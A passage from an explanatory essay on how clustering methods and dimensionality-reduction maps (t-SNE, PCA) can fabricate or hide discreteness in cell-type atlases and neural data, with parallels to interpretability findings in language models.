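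A successor called MMIDAS addresses the same problem at a larger scale. *Joint inference of discrete cell types and continuous type-specific variability* (2024) argues that clustering cells directly, or after reducing them to continuous variables, can lead to qualitative mistakes when there are hundreds or thousands of types. This concern is reasonable for an atlas with 5,322 clusters. But MMIDAS would assign every cell a type and a position even if the cells formed a pure continuum, so its output alone does not show that the types are discrete.

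The closest counterpart for language models is MFA, which assigns each activation to a single region, much as Marghi and colleagues assign each cell a single type. This assumption suits cells better than activations, because a cell presumably has only one type, while an activation combines many features. This may be why MFA performed poorly on Llama. The block-sparse dictionaries of Fel and colleagues do not limit each activation to a single region.

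### Maps that break a continuum or draw a curve

Researchers often judge whether data are discrete by looking at a two-dimensional map, but the map can mislead them in either direction. Many cell atlases use a method called t-SNE. For each cell, it converts the distances to all the others into probabilities, which are high for near neighbours and close to zero for the rest. It then arranges the cells on a page, calculates similar probabilities q from the distances there, and moves the cells to reduce

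sum over pairs of p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Here p_ij is the probability for cells i and j in the original data. Pairs that are far apart have p_ij near zero and contribute almost nothing to the sum. The map therefore preserves neighbours well, but the distance between two islands is a poor measure of how different their cells are.

The same property allows t-SNE to break a continuum into separate clusters. Suppose 10,000 cells lie evenly along a line, and each has 15 near neighbours on either side. There are about 150,000 pairs of neighbours, and cutting the line at one point separates only 120 of them, or less than 0.1%. If the algorithm starts with the cells in random positions, parts of the line can form in different areas of the plot. Joining them would improve the fit only slightly, and other cells may be in the way. Starting from the first two principal components makes such breaks less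 likely.

Harris and colleagues drew their ten hippocampal continents with a related method, so the continents alone are weaker evidence of discrete cell types than the separation the team measured between basket and axo-axonic cells. The same caution applies to the islands that Nellen and colleagues saw when they increased the pressure towards clusters.

Principal component analysis can lead to the opposite mistake by hiding a gap. If cells form two parallel lines, each one unit long, with an empty gap of 0.2 between them, variation along the lines accounts for 89% of the total variance, so the first component follows their length. On that component alone, the two groups overlap completely and look like a single continuum. Adding the second component would reveal the gap here, but real data have many more dimensions, and a gap can lie in any of them.

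Principal component analysis can also produce curves and waves from data that are merely smooth. Dyer and Kording discuss this problem in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), a commentary on Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). They warn that the method finds directions of high variance, which may not match the explanation that seems most natural from the plot.

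Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 genes at many depths in the cortex. Each gene's expression changes smoothly with depth, but every gene follows its own random path, with no shared pattern. Two depths will have similar expression if they are close together, and the similarity will depend mainly on the distance between them. As with the months of the year, a table of similarities like this has waves as its leading eigenvectors. If t is the depth, from 0 at the surface to 1 at the bottom, the first two are approximately

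cos(πt) and cos(2πt)

Because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting cos(2πt) against cos(πt) gives a parabola. The depths will therefore appear in order along an arc, even though no gene programme produces that shape. The arc shows only that neighbouring depths are similar.

In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) derives a general connection between principal components and waves for physical systems on a regular grid whose statistics are the same at every point. The components correspond to the waves that fit the grid, and each eigenvalue reflects how strong that wave is in the data.

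Recordings of neural populations can produce a similar artefact through small differences in timing. In an example from *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, every neuron carries the same brief signal z(t), but the signal reaches neuron i with a small shift τ_i. Its response is

a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

where a_i is the size of the response and z′ is the signal's rate of change. There is only one signal, yet the analysis finds a second component shaped like z′. Shifts like this arise easily when researchers combine neurons recorded in different sessions, so the population may appear to follow a curve through several dimensions when each neuron is doing the same thing at a slightly different time.

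The circles in language models come from real similarities between neighbouring months, but their shape adds little beyond that similarity. The interventions on days and character counts are much better evidence, because an artefact of plotting could not change which day a model names or where it breaks a line.
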